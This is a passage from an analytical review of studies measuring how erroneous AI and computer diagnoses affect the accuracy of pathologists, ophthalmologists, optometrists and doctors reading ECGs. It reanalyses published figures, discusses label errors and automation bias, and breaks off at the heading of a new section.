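The wrong-advice loss was about 7 percentage points, or 24% of the correct answers. Pathologists abandoned 12 of their 34 right answers and corrected four wrong ones. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, even if every reading were independent, so the trial is only weak evidence of a loss. It is no evidence that the loss is negligible, which is how a reader might take the 0.2%. That figure is a product of three others:

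harmful changes per reading = share of readings with wrong advice × share of those that were right unaided × share of right answers abandoned

In the lung trial, this rate is 2.3% × 28% × 35%, or about 0.2%. If the AI had been wrong in 20% of readings and the pathologists had reacted the same way, the rate would have been 2%.

Another problem with the 0.6% is that the AI was right in 20 of the 32 readings where accuracy fell, so wrong advice cannot explain the fall in those readings. Pathologists sometimes change their minds when they see the same slide twice, which may also explain a few of the other 12 changes.

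Guo and colleagues also report that when the AI was wrong, pathologists adopted its answer 77.5% of the time. In 81 of the 93 readings where they did so, they had already been wrong without the AI. Three of the four tasks had only two possible answers, so in those tasks a pathologist who was wrong alone had given the same wrong answer as the AI before seeing it.

The liver and lung results are closer than the published figures suggest when measured in the same way. The loss was about 27 points in the liver experiment and 7 in the lung trial, but the lung pathologists had fewer correct answers to lose, so the losses were about a third and a quarter of correct answers, respectively.

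In two of the lung tasks, judging malignancy during surgery and identifying the type of lung cancer, the AI got five cases wrong. Pathologists working alone were right in only 9 of 40 readings (23%) of those cases, and guessing would have given about 50%. When most pathologists and the AI agree on one answer and the reference standard gives the other, either the slide is misleading or the reference standard is wrong. For the surgical cases, a misleading slide is more likely, because pathologists had to judge tissue that had been quickly frozen, while the reference standard was the later diagnosis from properly preserved tissue. Other fields often have no such later diagnosis to check against.

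### Disagreement over moles and melanomas

Dermatology studies usually treat the pathologist's report as the correct answer. For example, in *Can Dermoscopy Be Used to Predict if a Melanoma Is In Situ*, seven observers judged from magnified images whether each of 184 melanomas had grown beyond the outer layer of the skin. Their answers matched the pathology report for 67% to 76% of the lesions, and the study counted every mismatch as the observer's error.

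Pathologists often disagree about the same tissue. In the American M-Path study, whose main results Elmore and colleagues published in 2017, practising pathologists from ten states interpreted skin biopsies that ranged from harmless moles to invasive melanoma. According to *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging*, which uses the same data, the 240 cases were split into five sets of 48, and each pathologist read one set twice, at least eight months apart. Everyone who read a case saw the same glass slide, so differences in the tissue sample could not cause disagreement.

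The study sorted the many possible diagnoses into a five-class scale. *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis* describes class I as benign lesions, classes II and III as moderately and severely abnormal moles, and classes IV and V as thin and thicker invasive melanomas. Pathologists agree best at the two ends of this scale. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* reports an agreement rate of only 50% for cases on the border between a severely abnormal mole and a thin melanoma.

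Some of this disagreement is systematic. Pathologists who specialise in skin were more likely than general surgical pathologists to call these borderline lesions melanomas rather than moles. Standards also seem to change over time. When pathologists at Massachusetts General Hospital re-examined lesions from 20 years earlier without knowing the original diagnosis, they classified about a third of those originally diagnosed as abnormal moles as melanomas.

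A second opinion can therefore change which diagnosis counts as correct. In *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, two specialists at a melanoma unit reviewed 121 lesions that other pathologists had diagnosed. Their opinion differed from the first in 56% of cases, and in five cases they changed the diagnosis from benign mole to melanoma. If an AI had called those five lesions melanomas, it would have been wrong by the first report and right by the second. The unit probably reviewed harder lesions than an ordinary laboratory does, which would make 56% too high as a general rate of disagreement.

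Tschandl and colleagues left out lesions with ambiguous reports, but this only partly solves the problem, because another pathologist might still dispute a confident report.

### Mislabelled cases among the AI's errors

A few wrong reference diagnoses, or labels, can account for a large share of the cases in which the AI appears to be wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 lesions with two possible diagnoses, 2% of the labels are wrong, and the AI gives the true diagnosis 92% of the time. Among the 980 correctly labelled lesions, the AI makes about 78 real errors. Among the 20 mislabelled ones, it is right about 18 times, but each of those counts as an error because it contradicts the label. So nearly a fifth of the AI's apparent errors are mistakes in the labels.

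The proportion of supposed wrong-AI cases that are mislabelled rises as the AI improves. If the AI gives the true diagnosis 98% of the time, it makes about 20 real errors and about 20 apparent ones, so half of these cases are mislabelled. This could matter in the lung trial, which had only 15 wrong-AI cases. If 1% of the 658 labels were wrong and the AI was usually right on those cases, about six of the 15 would be label mistakes.

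When a case is mislabelled and the AI is right, a clinician who follows the AI moves closer to the true diagnosis, but the experiment counts this as a loss of accuracy. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases recorded as AI errors, 20 have the wrong label. Readers lose 10 percentage points of accuracy on the 80 real errors. On the other 20, their agreement with the label falls by 20 points because the AI leads them to the true diagnosis. The table assumes two possible diagnoses and uses a made-up starting accuracy.

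| Readers' answers | Real AI errors (80) | Mislabelled cases (20) | All 100 cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agree with the label, without AI | 60% | 50% | 58% |
| Agree with the label, with AI | 50% | 30% | 46% |
| Truly correct, without AI | 60% | 50% | 58% |
| Truly correct, with AI | 50% | 70% | 54% |

The experiment would report a loss of 12 points, while the true loss over the same 100 cases is 4. In general, if *m* is the share of mislabelled cases, *L* is the loss on real errors and *G* is the gain on mislabelled cases:

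measured loss = (1 − *m*) × *L* + *m* × *G*

true loss = (1 − *m*) × *L* − *m* × *G*

The true loss over all 100 cases differs from the loss caused by wrong advice, though, because the AI was right on 20 of them. On the 80 cases it actually got wrong, the loss is 10 points. The measured loss of 12 points is therefore three times the true loss over all 100 cases, but only slightly more than the loss caused by wrong advice.

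Mislabelled cases can make the loss from truly wrong advice look larger or smaller than it is, depending on how much the AI sways readers on those cases. In the example, readers shift by 20 points on the mislabelled cases and 10 on the real errors, so the measured loss is too high. If they had ignored the AI on the mislabelled cases, the measured loss would have been 8 points, below the true loss of 10.

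The dermatologists in Maron's study lost about 22 points of accuracy when the network contradicted the biopsy result. Mistakes in the biopsy reports would probably not change the main finding that wrong output did considerable harm. Suppose a fifth of the network's apparent errors were really mistakes in the reports, and the dermatologists gained 15 points on those lesions, as they did when the network agreed with the report. Their loss on the network's real errors would then be about 24 points, and their true loss over all the apparent errors would be 16.

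This problem affects planted errors much less than the natural errors of an accurate AI. If experimenters choose at random which cases get wrong output, mislabelled cases are no more common among those cases than in the whole set. With 2% of labels wrong, about 2% of the planted errors would really be correct advice, too few to matter much.

Wrong labels can also hide harm. Developers often train an AI on diagnoses from the same kind of pathologists who supply the reference standard, so the AI may learn their mistakes. When the AI and the label share an error, researchers count the case as one the AI got right. A reader who abandons a correct diagnosis to follow the AI then appears to have benefited from it.

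### Panels, follow-up and disputed cases

The usual remedy is a panel of experts, which researchers also use for retinal images. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But experts with the same training share many mistakes, and adding more of them to the panel doesn't remove those. Three skin specialists might outvote a general pathologist on every borderline lesion without being right more often. Nor can a panel settle where the line between a mole and a melanoma should be. Its members also need to work without seeing the AI's output, or the AI may influence the reference standard as well as the readers.

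Additional tests that provide new information can help more than additional opinions. In the liver experiment, one specialist checked every diagnosis using the patient's records and, where available, special stains that show which proteins the cells contain, and found no conflict with the original diagnoses. The 11 pathologists saw only the ordinary slide. The researchers also excluded tumours that combined both cancers. The labels are therefore probably better than those based on another look at the same slide, although only one person checked them.

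Following patients over time can reveal some mistakes. If a mole diagnosed as harmless later spreads, the diagnosis was wrong. But a lesion that never returns may have been a harmless mole or a melanoma that the surgeon removed completely. Follow-up is therefore least useful for the thin melanomas that cause the most disagreement. It works better in breast screening, where a missed cancer stays in the breast and usually becomes apparent later.

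Researchers can also report the loss twice, once for all cases and once without the cases the panel disagreed on. In the example of 100 cases, removing the 20 mislabelled ones would give the correct loss of 10 points on the real errors. In practice, a panel would also disagree on many hard cases that are correctly labelled. If clinicians rely on AI most when they are unsure, as Kiani and colleagues suspect, leaving those cases out would make the loss look too small. A loss that is similar in both calculations is unlikely to come from bad labels.

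Researchers should decide which cases are disputed before they look at the AI's output. Rechecking only the cases where the AI disagreed with the label would correct the labels that make the AI look worse than it is, but miss those where the AI and the label share the same mistake.

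## Eye images

Much of the research on AI for eye images concerns diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can lead to blindness. Three screening systems have FDA approval, according to Retinal Physician. There is little evidence on how an eye AI's errors affect clinicians' accuracy, and most of it comes from small experiments. This may be partly because some systems work without a clinician. The FDA approved the first of these in 2018 (Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues, 2024, *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*).

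### Five grades of retinopathy

Doctors grade retinopathy from a fundus photograph, a picture of the back of the eye. The usual scale has five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. Researchers often use moderate as the threshold for referring a patient to a specialist.

The difference between mild and moderate diabetic retinopathy can depend on whether one red dot is a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel) or a haemorrhage. Dust on the lens can look like either. To settle such cases, three retina specialists in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) graded each image independently, then discussed every disagreement until they all agreed.

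Each of the three specialists, working alone, had recognised 74% to 82% of the images that the panel finally graded as moderate or worse retinopathy. Taking the majority vote of the three raised this to 88%. The panel identified the other 12% only through discussion, so an experiment that used the majority vote as the correct answer would have counted an AI as wrong for flagging those images.

### Grade probabilities and heatmaps

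Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, used a panel's grades as the reference standard for 1,796 images. Ten ophthalmologists, five generalists and five retina specialists or trainees, graded images in three conditions: the photograph alone, the photograph with the model's probability for each grade, or the photograph with the probabilities and a heatmap.

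| What readers saw | Sensitivity for moderate or worse | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Photograph only | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| With grade probabilities | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| With probabilities and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Readers also chose the exact grade more often when they saw the probabilities. With the heatmaps, readers were more accurate than unaided readers on patients with retinopathy but less accurate on patients without it (p = 0.006). "None" is the lowest grade, so every mistake on a healthy eye is over-grading. Readers may have taken a highlighted patch for a sign of disease. The abstract doesn't give the size of the drop in accuracy, but specificity for moderate or worse retinopathy was only about one point lower than without AI, so many of the extra mistakes may have been grades of "mild".

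The abstract also gives no separate result for the images that the model got wrong, so we don't know how much accuracy the clinicians lost when its advice was wrong. According to a press account (Medical Xpress, 2019), general ophthalmologists with assistance matched the model's accuracy and retina specialists exceeded it. The specialists must therefore have been right on some images that the model got wrong. The generalists could have copied all of the model's answers, or corrected some of its mistakes and made others of their own.

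The blog post *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) describes one image that the panel graded as moderate retinopathy. The model gave its highest probability to no retinopathy, and two of three unaided ophthalmologists also graded the image as healthy. But all three who saw the model's probabilities graded it correctly, perhaps because the model had given some probability to "moderate" and this made them look again. A display with only the model's top answer would not have shown them that probability. However, this is a single image that the researchers chose as an illustration.

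### Optometrists and retinal scans

Carmichael and colleagues do report results for wrong AI output. They tested 30 optometrists at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London on optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. The optometrists chose one of ten diagnoses for each of 30 patients. They saw ten cases without AI output, ten with the AI's probability for each diagnosis, and ten with those probabilities and a segmentation (a coloured overlay that marks features such as fluid). The reference standard was the diagnosis an ophthalmologist had made in person.

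The errors were natural ones, but the researchers deliberately selected cases that contained them, along with many in which the AI gave high probabilities to more than one diagnosis. (The abstract says that 20% of the AI's outputs were wrong, but the results count three cases in ten.)

| Optometrists' accuracy | AI right (7 cases) | AI wrong (3 cases) | All 10 cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without AI | not reported | not reported | 81% |
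| With AI diagnosis | 95% | 28% | 75% |
| With AI diagnosis and segmentation | 83% | 33% | 68% |

With the AI diagnosis alone, optometrists' accuracy was 67 points higher when the AI was right than when it was wrong. The loss from wrong advice is harder to work out because the cases without AI were different patients, matched by diagnosis and difficulty. Optometrists gave 18 fewer correct answers out of 300 with the AI diagnosis than without it. If the matching worked and right output did no harm, all 18 came from the 90 answers given with wrong output, so the loss was at least 20 points. If the optometrists would have scored 81% unaided on those 90, as they did on the cases without AI, the loss was 53 points. The true figure is probably between the two, since the AI may have made its errors on harder scans.

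Even the 20 points are uncertain, because the overall fall from 81% to 75% was barely significant and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded three cases of epiretinal membrane, a thin layer of scar tissue on the retina. But the optometrists do seem to have followed the AI. When the AI was wrong, they gave 65 wrong answers, and 58 of these matched the AI's diagnosis. With ten options, so many matches would rarely happen by chance, although a misleading scan could have led both to the same mistake.

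Adding the segmentation narrowed the right-wrong gap to about 50 points, mainly because optometrists did worse when the AI's diagnosis was right. They gave 25 fewer correct answers on those cases, and two of the cases account for 16 of the 25. In one, the AI correctly called the eye normal, but the overlay marked traces of epiretinal membrane and seven optometrists diagnosed that instead. In the other, the AI correctly diagnosed dry macular degeneration, but the overlay marked possible fluid and 11 optometrists diagnosed the wet form.

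An AI can mislead clinicians even when its diagnosis is right, if it also displays something they misread. The heatmaps in the retinopathy experiment may have misled clinicians about healthy eyes in this way. Carmichael and colleagues point out that the developers trained the segmentation to mark any trace of a feature, however harmless, and that a specialist might also have diagnosed the membrane. The optometrists still reported trusting the AI more when they saw the overlay.

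### Planted errors on corneal photographs

The clearest loss of accuracy in an eye experiment comes from a study of the cornea, the transparent front of the eye. In *The importance of clinical experience in AI-assisted corneal diagnosis* (Maehara, Ueno and colleagues, 2025), 23 Japanese ophthalmologists judged whether the inflammation in each of 60 photographs was due to infection or the immune system. The answer affects whether a doctor prescribes steroid drops, which can make an infection worse.

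The ophthalmologists judged the photographs first without AI and then with output from an AI called CorneAI. CorneAI had classified all 60 photographs correctly, so the researchers altered its output for 18 of them.

| Group | Readers | Correct without AI | Correct with wrong AI | Wrong-advice loss (points) | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Corneal specialists | 7 | 60.3% | 53.2% | 7.1 | 12% |
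| Other board-certified ophthalmologists | 7 | 58.7% | 30.2% | 28.5 | 49% |
| Residents | 9 | 53.1% | 32.7% | 20.4 | 38% |
| All | 23 | 56.3% | 38.2% | 18.1 | 32% |

Only two answers were possible, so chance was 50%. Unaided, the ophthalmologists scored barely above that on the 18 altered photographs, because the researchers had picked ones where the two conditions are hard to tell apart. When the AI was wrong, the residents and the non-specialists scored well below chance. If they had only been unsure, they would have scored around 50%, so they must have been following the AI.

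When CorneAI was right, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 92.1%. Accuracy with the AI was therefore 54 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong, which is three times the accuracy lost when it was wrong. Half of that gap, 27 points, existed before anyone saw the AI's output, because the altered photographs were harder. Over the whole set, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and total accuracy was 75.2% without AI and 75.9% with it.

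The corneal specialists' loss of 7 points was not statistically significant, but with only seven readers it could still be real, so Maehara and colleagues go too far in concluding that the specialists were not misled. The specialists did lose much less than the others, and years in practice don't seem to explain the difference. The other board-certified ophthalmologists averaged 7.4 years in ophthalmology, against 2.9 for the residents, yet lost more than the residents did. Knowledge of corneal disease may matter more than general experience. The Moorfields study, which classed optometrists by their experience in retinal clinics, found no significant effect of experience on diagnosis.

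### Small average losses on glaucoma and early retinopathy

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, usually without early symptoms. In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists' judgments in glaucoma* (Kashiwagi, Toyoura and colleagues, 2025), 45 ophthalmologists classified 120 fundus photographs as showing no, mild, moderate or severe glaucoma. They did this first unaided and then, at least a week later, with labels from a simulated AI. The labels were wrong for 30% of the photographs, always by one level.

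Ophthalmologists were right 63.9% of the time when the label was right and 47.9% when it was wrong. Almost all of this 16-point gap seems to come from the benefit of right labels, because unaided accuracy over all the photographs was 48.4%. Kashiwagi and colleagues found no significant loss on the photographs with wrong labels. If those photographs were as hard as the rest, the published averages imply that trainees fell from about 45% to 41.5% and experts rose from about 51% to 53%.

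The difficulty of the task is part of the explanation. The reference standard for severity was a visual field test whose results the ophthalmologists could not see, so they had few correct answers to lose. Practice may also have raised their scores in the second round.

The average does not show how wrong labels affected the trainees on healthy eyes, which were much easier to classify. They recognised 84.6% of these when the label was right but only 51.5% when it was "mild glaucoma". Their total accuracy on healthy eyes did not change significantly between the rounds. If it was about 75% in both, as the second-round figures suggest, the wrong labels lowered their accuracy on the mislabelled healthy eyes by roughly 23 points.

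*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found no significant loss either. Six ophthalmologists decided whether fundus photographs showed any retinopathy, including mild cases that are easy to miss. The model had made natural errors on 15 of the 60 photographs in each condition. Accuracy over all the photographs was 61% without AI, 76% with the model's prediction, and 79% when boxes also marked the suspicious regions.

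The ophthalmologists' accuracy did not change significantly on the photographs that the model got wrong, and Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that the model's errors did no harm. But with six ophthalmologists and 15 such photographs, each condition produced only 90 relevant answers, so the experiment could easily have missed a loss of 10 percentage points. The ophthalmologists also did worse on these photographs than on the others even without AI, so their accuracy had less room to fall. Three of the six co-wrote the paper.

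Non-specialists might be easier to mislead. *AI-Augmented Fundus Disease Screening by Non-Ophthalmologist Physicians* reports that four physicians' average accuracy rose from 44% to 65% with an AI that was right 84.5% of the time. They changed 751 wrong answers to right ones and 189 right answers to wrong ones. But the results table doesn't show how many of those 189 changes happened when the AI was wrong, so we can't calculate how much accuracy the physicians lost to wrong advice.

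### One-grade errors and missed referrals

A loss of accuracy on a graded scale can have very different consequences for patients. The table below shows some possible errors in grading retinopathy, assuming that a grade of moderate or worse leads to a referral.

| Panel's grade | Reader's grade | Grades apart | Result for the patient |
|---|---|---:|---|
| None | Mild | 1 | No referral, as intended |
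| Moderate | Mild | 1 | Missed referral |
| Severe | Moderate | 1 | Referral, perhaps with less urgency |
| None | Moderate | 2 | Unneeded referral |
| Proliferative | Moderate | 2 | Referral, perhaps with far too little urgency |

As with BI-RADS, scoring only exact matches on the five-grade scale counts every wrong grade the same. Sayres and colleagues also used quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises each error by the square of its distance from the correct grade. It penalises the error on the proliferative eye four times as heavily as calling a moderate eye mild, although only the patient with the moderate eye goes without a referral.

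The sensitivity figures are more useful here because they concern the referral threshold. Out of 1,000 images with moderate or worse retinopathy, unaided readers would miss about 206, readers shown the AI's grade probabilities would miss about 125, and readers shown both the probabilities and the heatmaps would miss about 113. These figures still combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong.

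The kind of error an AI tends to make also matters. Krause and colleagues tested a model that Sayres and Krause say they later used with the ophthalmologists. It disagreed with the panel on 257 images and was off by two or more grades on 56 of them. On 53 of those 56, its grade was too high. The developers had set the model to be very sensitive. A reader who accepted its large errors would therefore send some patients to a specialist unnecessarily but would seldom miss serious disease because of them.

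Most of the other eye experiments don't report how often wrong output led to a missed referral. Of the 36 wrong labels in the glaucoma study, only four or five marked a diseased eye as healthy, and the results combine these with mild cases labelled as moderate. Djoumessi and colleagues counted both mild and moderate retinopathy as disease, so their result for wrong output combines patients who need monitoring with patients who need a specialist. Carmichael and colleagues asked the optometrists for a referral decision in every case, but based their main analysis on the diagnoses because referral depends on local rules.

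## Electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a set of lines called a tracing. Researchers started writing software to interpret tracings soon after they learned to digitise them in the 1950s, and such software now makes more than 100 million interpretations a year in the United States, according to GE Healthcare's *The Role of an ECG Interpretation Algorithm*. (GE Healthcare sells ECG machines, but it takes these claims from a review in a medical journal.) Most modern machines print a suggested diagnosis with the tracing, so doctors have been seeing wrong machine advice on ECGs for decades, whereas many of the readers in the image experiments were new to AI.

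Doctors also have reason to want help reading ECGs. A meta-analysis cited in *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* found a median accuracy of 42% for medical students and 74.9% for cardiologists.

In *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error* (2003), Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti tested how the printed interpretations affect doctors. They gave internal medicine residents two equally difficult sets of ECGs. One group read the first set with the computer's interpretation and the second without it, and the other group did the reverse. The errors were ones the computer had actually made, as judged by two cardiologists who read the same ECGs. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) gives the main results.

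| Computer's interpretation | Residents correct without it | Residents correct with it | Change (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | 53% | 68% | +15 |
| Wrong | 57% | 48% | −9 |

When the computer's advice was wrong, the residents' accuracy was 9 percentage points lower than when they worked alone, a loss of about 16% of their correct answers. This drop was not statistically significant. With the computer's advice, they were 20 points more accurate when it was right than when it was wrong. Working alone, they did slightly better on the findings the computer got wrong than on those it got right, so its errors did not fall on findings that were especially hard for them. If they always reacted this way, the computer would have to be wrong about 60% of the time before it did them more harm than good.

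### Agreement by coincidence

Tsai and colleagues also counted how often the residents agreed with the computer's wrong interpretations. They did so about 68% of the time when they could see the interpretation. But they also gave the same wrong answer about 35% of the time when they could not see it. That agreement was coincidental, and an experiment should subtract it before blaming the computer:

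agreement due to the advice = agreement when the advice is shown − agreement when it is hidden

Residents agreed with the computer's wrong interpretations 68% of the time when they saw them and 35% of the time when they did not, a difference of 33 points. About half of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, so the 68% alone overstates the computer's influence by a factor of about two. If seeing a wrong interpretation made no one less likely to give it, then it changed about half of the 65% of answers that would not otherwise have matched the computer's mistake.

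A doctor and the software can agree on a wrong answer by coincidence, even when the doctor isn't guessing, because the same feature of a tracing can mislead both. In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart beat chaotically and the pulse becomes irregular. Extra beats can also make a normal rhythm irregular. In Lindow's own study, they were present in about half of the tracings that the software wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm, atrial flutter. A doctor in a hurry might make the same mistake without seeing the software's answer. Such coincidences are probably less common when experimenters plant the errors, unless they choose wrong answers that people often give.

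The 33-point rise in agreement can't be compared directly with the 9-point loss of accuracy. With the wrong interpretation on the page, residents were right 48% of the time and agreed with it 68% of the time. These add up to 116%, so the two percentages must count different things. This may be because a tracing can have several findings, so a resident could recognise a real one and still accept a false one printed beside it.

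Lindow and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995) in which the computer gave the wrong rhythm for two of the ECGs. Only 24% of the physicians corrected one of these errors, and 10% corrected the other. Some of the physicians would presumably have misread those rhythms on their own, and without an estimate of how many, it is hard to tell how much the low correction rates reflect reliance on the computer.

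### The headline drops of 43% and 59%

*Automation bias in medicine* (Bond, Novotny and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger experiment in which accuracy "dropped by 43.20% and 58.95%" among cardiology fellows and other fellows when they saw an incorrect automated diagnosis. This loss seems much greater, but the abstract doesn't give the accuracy before the drop.

*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, by Novotny, Bond and colleagues, almost certainly describes the same experiment, since the design and the total of 9,000 readings are the same. Thirty junior doctors at a hospital in Brno, half training in cardiology and half in other specialties, each read 100 ECGs three times. In one round they had no suggested diagnosis. In another they had one suggestion per ECG, which they could confirm or replace with their own diagnosis, and the researchers had deliberately made half of the suggestions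 wrong. In the last round they chose from four suggestions, which always included the right one. The rounds were four weeks apart, and half of the doctors did the single-suggestion round before the unaided one, so practice should not have favoured either.

Three experienced cardiologists agreed on the reference diagnoses. Two cardiologists then scored each answer as correct, almost correct, incorrect or dangerously incorrect. For example, a doctor who noticed only a fault in the heart's electrical conduction on a tracing that also showed a heart attack would have given a dangerously incorrect answer.

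The headline drops are almost certainly measured from accuracy with right suggestions, which makes them right-wrong gaps. Novotny and colleagues found that the odds of a correct answer were 1.40 times as high with no suggestion as with a wrong one (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.60), and 10.87 times as high with a right suggestion as with a wrong one. Whatever the starting accuracy, an odds ratio of 1.40 corresponds to a drop of at most about 8 percentage points. A drop of 43 points would need an odds ratio of at least 6.3. Even if the 43% were a relative fall, the odds ratio would have to be at least 1.76, which is above the confidence interval for no suggestion against a wrong one.

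If the figures are in percentage points, they can also be used to estimate roughly how accurate the doctors were when the suggestion was wrong. The estimate below counts agreement with a right suggestion as a correct answer and subtracts the gap from that rate.

| Doctors | Agreed with right suggestion | Agreed with wrong suggestion | Right-wrong gap (points) | Estimated accuracy with wrong suggestion |
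|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cardiology fellows | 89.6% | 30.7% | 43 | about 46% |
| Other fellows | 87.5% | 42.3% | 59 | about 29% |

The last column averages about 38%. Applying the odds ratio of 1.40 to that gives an unaided accuracy of about 46%, so wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 8 points, or 18% of the answers doctors would have got right unaided. This is close to the result of Tsai's trial, even though one experiment used planted errors and the other natural ones. The confidence interval corresponds to a loss of roughly 5 to 11 points. It is probably too narrow, because the model appears to treat the readings as independent when they came from only 30 doctors and 100 ECGs.

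The doctors accepted more than a third of the wrong suggestions but lost only about 8 points of accuracy. Many of the wrong suggestions they accepted must have been for ECGs they would have misread anyway. In some cases, they may have reached the same wrong answer on their own. The same doctors also read the same ECGs without suggestions, so Novotny and colleagues could have checked this, but they don't report how often the unaided answers matched the wrong suggestions.

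Bond and colleagues conclude that automation bias affects less expert physicians more. The difference between the cardiology fellows' gap of 43 points and the other fellows' gap of 59 is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The two groups were about equally accurate with right suggestions, but the cardiology fellows were more accurate in every other condition, including reading alone. The other fellows therefore gained more from right suggestions, which would widen their gap even if wrong suggestions harmed both groups equally. They also accepted more of the wrong suggestions, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The conclusion may still be right, because Novotny and colleagues report that suggestions changed the other fellows' accuracy more than the cardiology fellows', compared with reading alone.

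Wrong suggestions also made the doctors less confident in their correct answers. On a ten-point scale, the cardiology fellows' average confidence in those answers was 8.40 when the suggestion was right and 7.76 when it was wrong.

Novotny and colleagues suggest that ECG machines should print several possible diagnoses to stop doctors fixing on one. The odds of a correct answer were 4.43 times as high with four suggestions as with a single wrong one. But the right answer was always among the four, and the doctors knew they had to pick one of them, so guessing would have scored 25%. Everyone also did this round last. A fairer test would sometimes leave the right diagnosis off the list, as real software would.

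### Wrong readings and unneeded treatment

A wrong computer interpretation can change the treatment a doctor recommends without changing the diagnosis. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) randomly assigned residents to read the same ECG with or without an erroneous computer interpretation. The interpretation did not affect how the residents read the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of those who did not.

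The difference was also large among residents who thought the ECG showed ischaemia (too little blood reaching the heart muscle). Of these, 54% recommended the procedure with the computer's interpretation and 25% without it. The interpretation may have made them more willing to act on what they already believed. If so, a wrong interpretation can do harm even when a clinician only happens to agree with it, and an experiment that scores only the diagnosis will not detect that harm. Southern and Arnsten used a single ECG, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for others.

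Hospital and clinic records show what happens to patients after such errors. *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) re-examined 2,298 ECGs that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong on 442 ECGs from 382 patients. Atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke, so doctors often prescribe anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding.

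The physician who ordered the ECG did not correct the mistake for 92 of those 382 patients (24%). Of the 382, 39 (10%) received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the heart's rhythm, and 90 (24%) had unnecessary tests. The 39 treated patients would be 42% of the 92 whose diagnosis nobody corrected, which is the figure Lindow and colleagues give for changes in patients' care.

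Lindow and colleagues did a similar study in Swedish primary care, using ECGs from the first half of 2016. In *Erroneous Computer Electrocardiogram Interpretation of Atrial Fibrillation and Its Clinical Consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012), two cardiologists reread ECGs from a hospital.

| Study | Setting | Computer diagnoses that were wrong | Wrong diagnoses left uncorrected |
|---|---|---:|---:|
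| Bae and colleagues | Hospital | 9% | 15% |
| Bogun and colleagues | Hospital | 19% | 24% |
| Lindow and colleagues | Primary care | 9% | 47% |

The Swedish doctors accepted 36 of the 77 wrong computer diagnoses for which the records included their own interpretation. Twelve patients started anticoagulants because of a wrong diagnosis. None had a major bleed recorded, and five later received a correct diagnosis. In nine cases the doctor asked a cardiologist, who corrected the mistake every time. A third expert checked every ECG that the first two thought the computer had got wrong, so few of its supposed errors are likely to be mistakes in the reference standard.

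None of these studies measured how doctors would have read the same ECGs without the computer's diagnosis, so the uncorrected errors don't measure lost accuracy. In Tsai's trial, residents who hadn't seen the computer's wrong diagnosis made the same mistake about 35% of the time. If the physicians in Bogun's study would have made the computer's mistakes at a similar rate on their own, coincidence alone could explain why they left 24% of the wrong diagnoses uncorrected.

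But the computer's label may have done more harm in practice than that comparison suggests. About half of the misdiagnosed Swedish patients had come for a routine visit, and only 3% had come because of palpitations. Without the label, some of their doctors might not have considered atrial fibrillation. The studies also cover only false alarms, not cases where the software missed atrial fibrillation and its normal reading might falsely reassure a doctor.

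### Deep-learning software

Newer ECG software uses deep learning, but there seems to be little evidence yet on how its mistakes affect doctors. Much of the research has compared the software with doctors instead of studying doctors who use it. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* reviews several such comparisons, in which the AI had higher sensitivity and specificity than the doctors.

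In *Performance of an artificial intelligence-powered smartphone application in the UK clinical settings*, health professionals and an app called PMcardio each gave 76 readings of eight types of ECG. The professionals were right 88% of the time on a normal rhythm but only 38% of the time on a blockage of the left main coronary artery. The app was right every time, so the study could not have measured the harm from wrong advice even if the professionals had seen the app's answers.

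*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) examined physicians' changes to automated reports in a set of 159,630 ECGs from everyday use. As with the scans for blood clots in the lungs, the rate of changes alone can't show whether physicians were still checking the software.

Deep learning may also change what doctors can check. A cardiologist can look at a tracing and see that the rhythm is not atrial fibrillation. But according to *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, some newer systems estimate whether the heart muscle is weakening, or whether the patient will later develop atrial fibrillation, from patterns that human readers are poorly equipped to see. Doctors reading alone would make few correct diagnoses of this kind, so an experiment would probably find that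 wrong advice reduced their accuracy only slightly. They would also have little chance of noticing the software's errors without ordering another test, such as an ultrasound scan of the heart.

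## Acute-care cases with deliberately wrong AI

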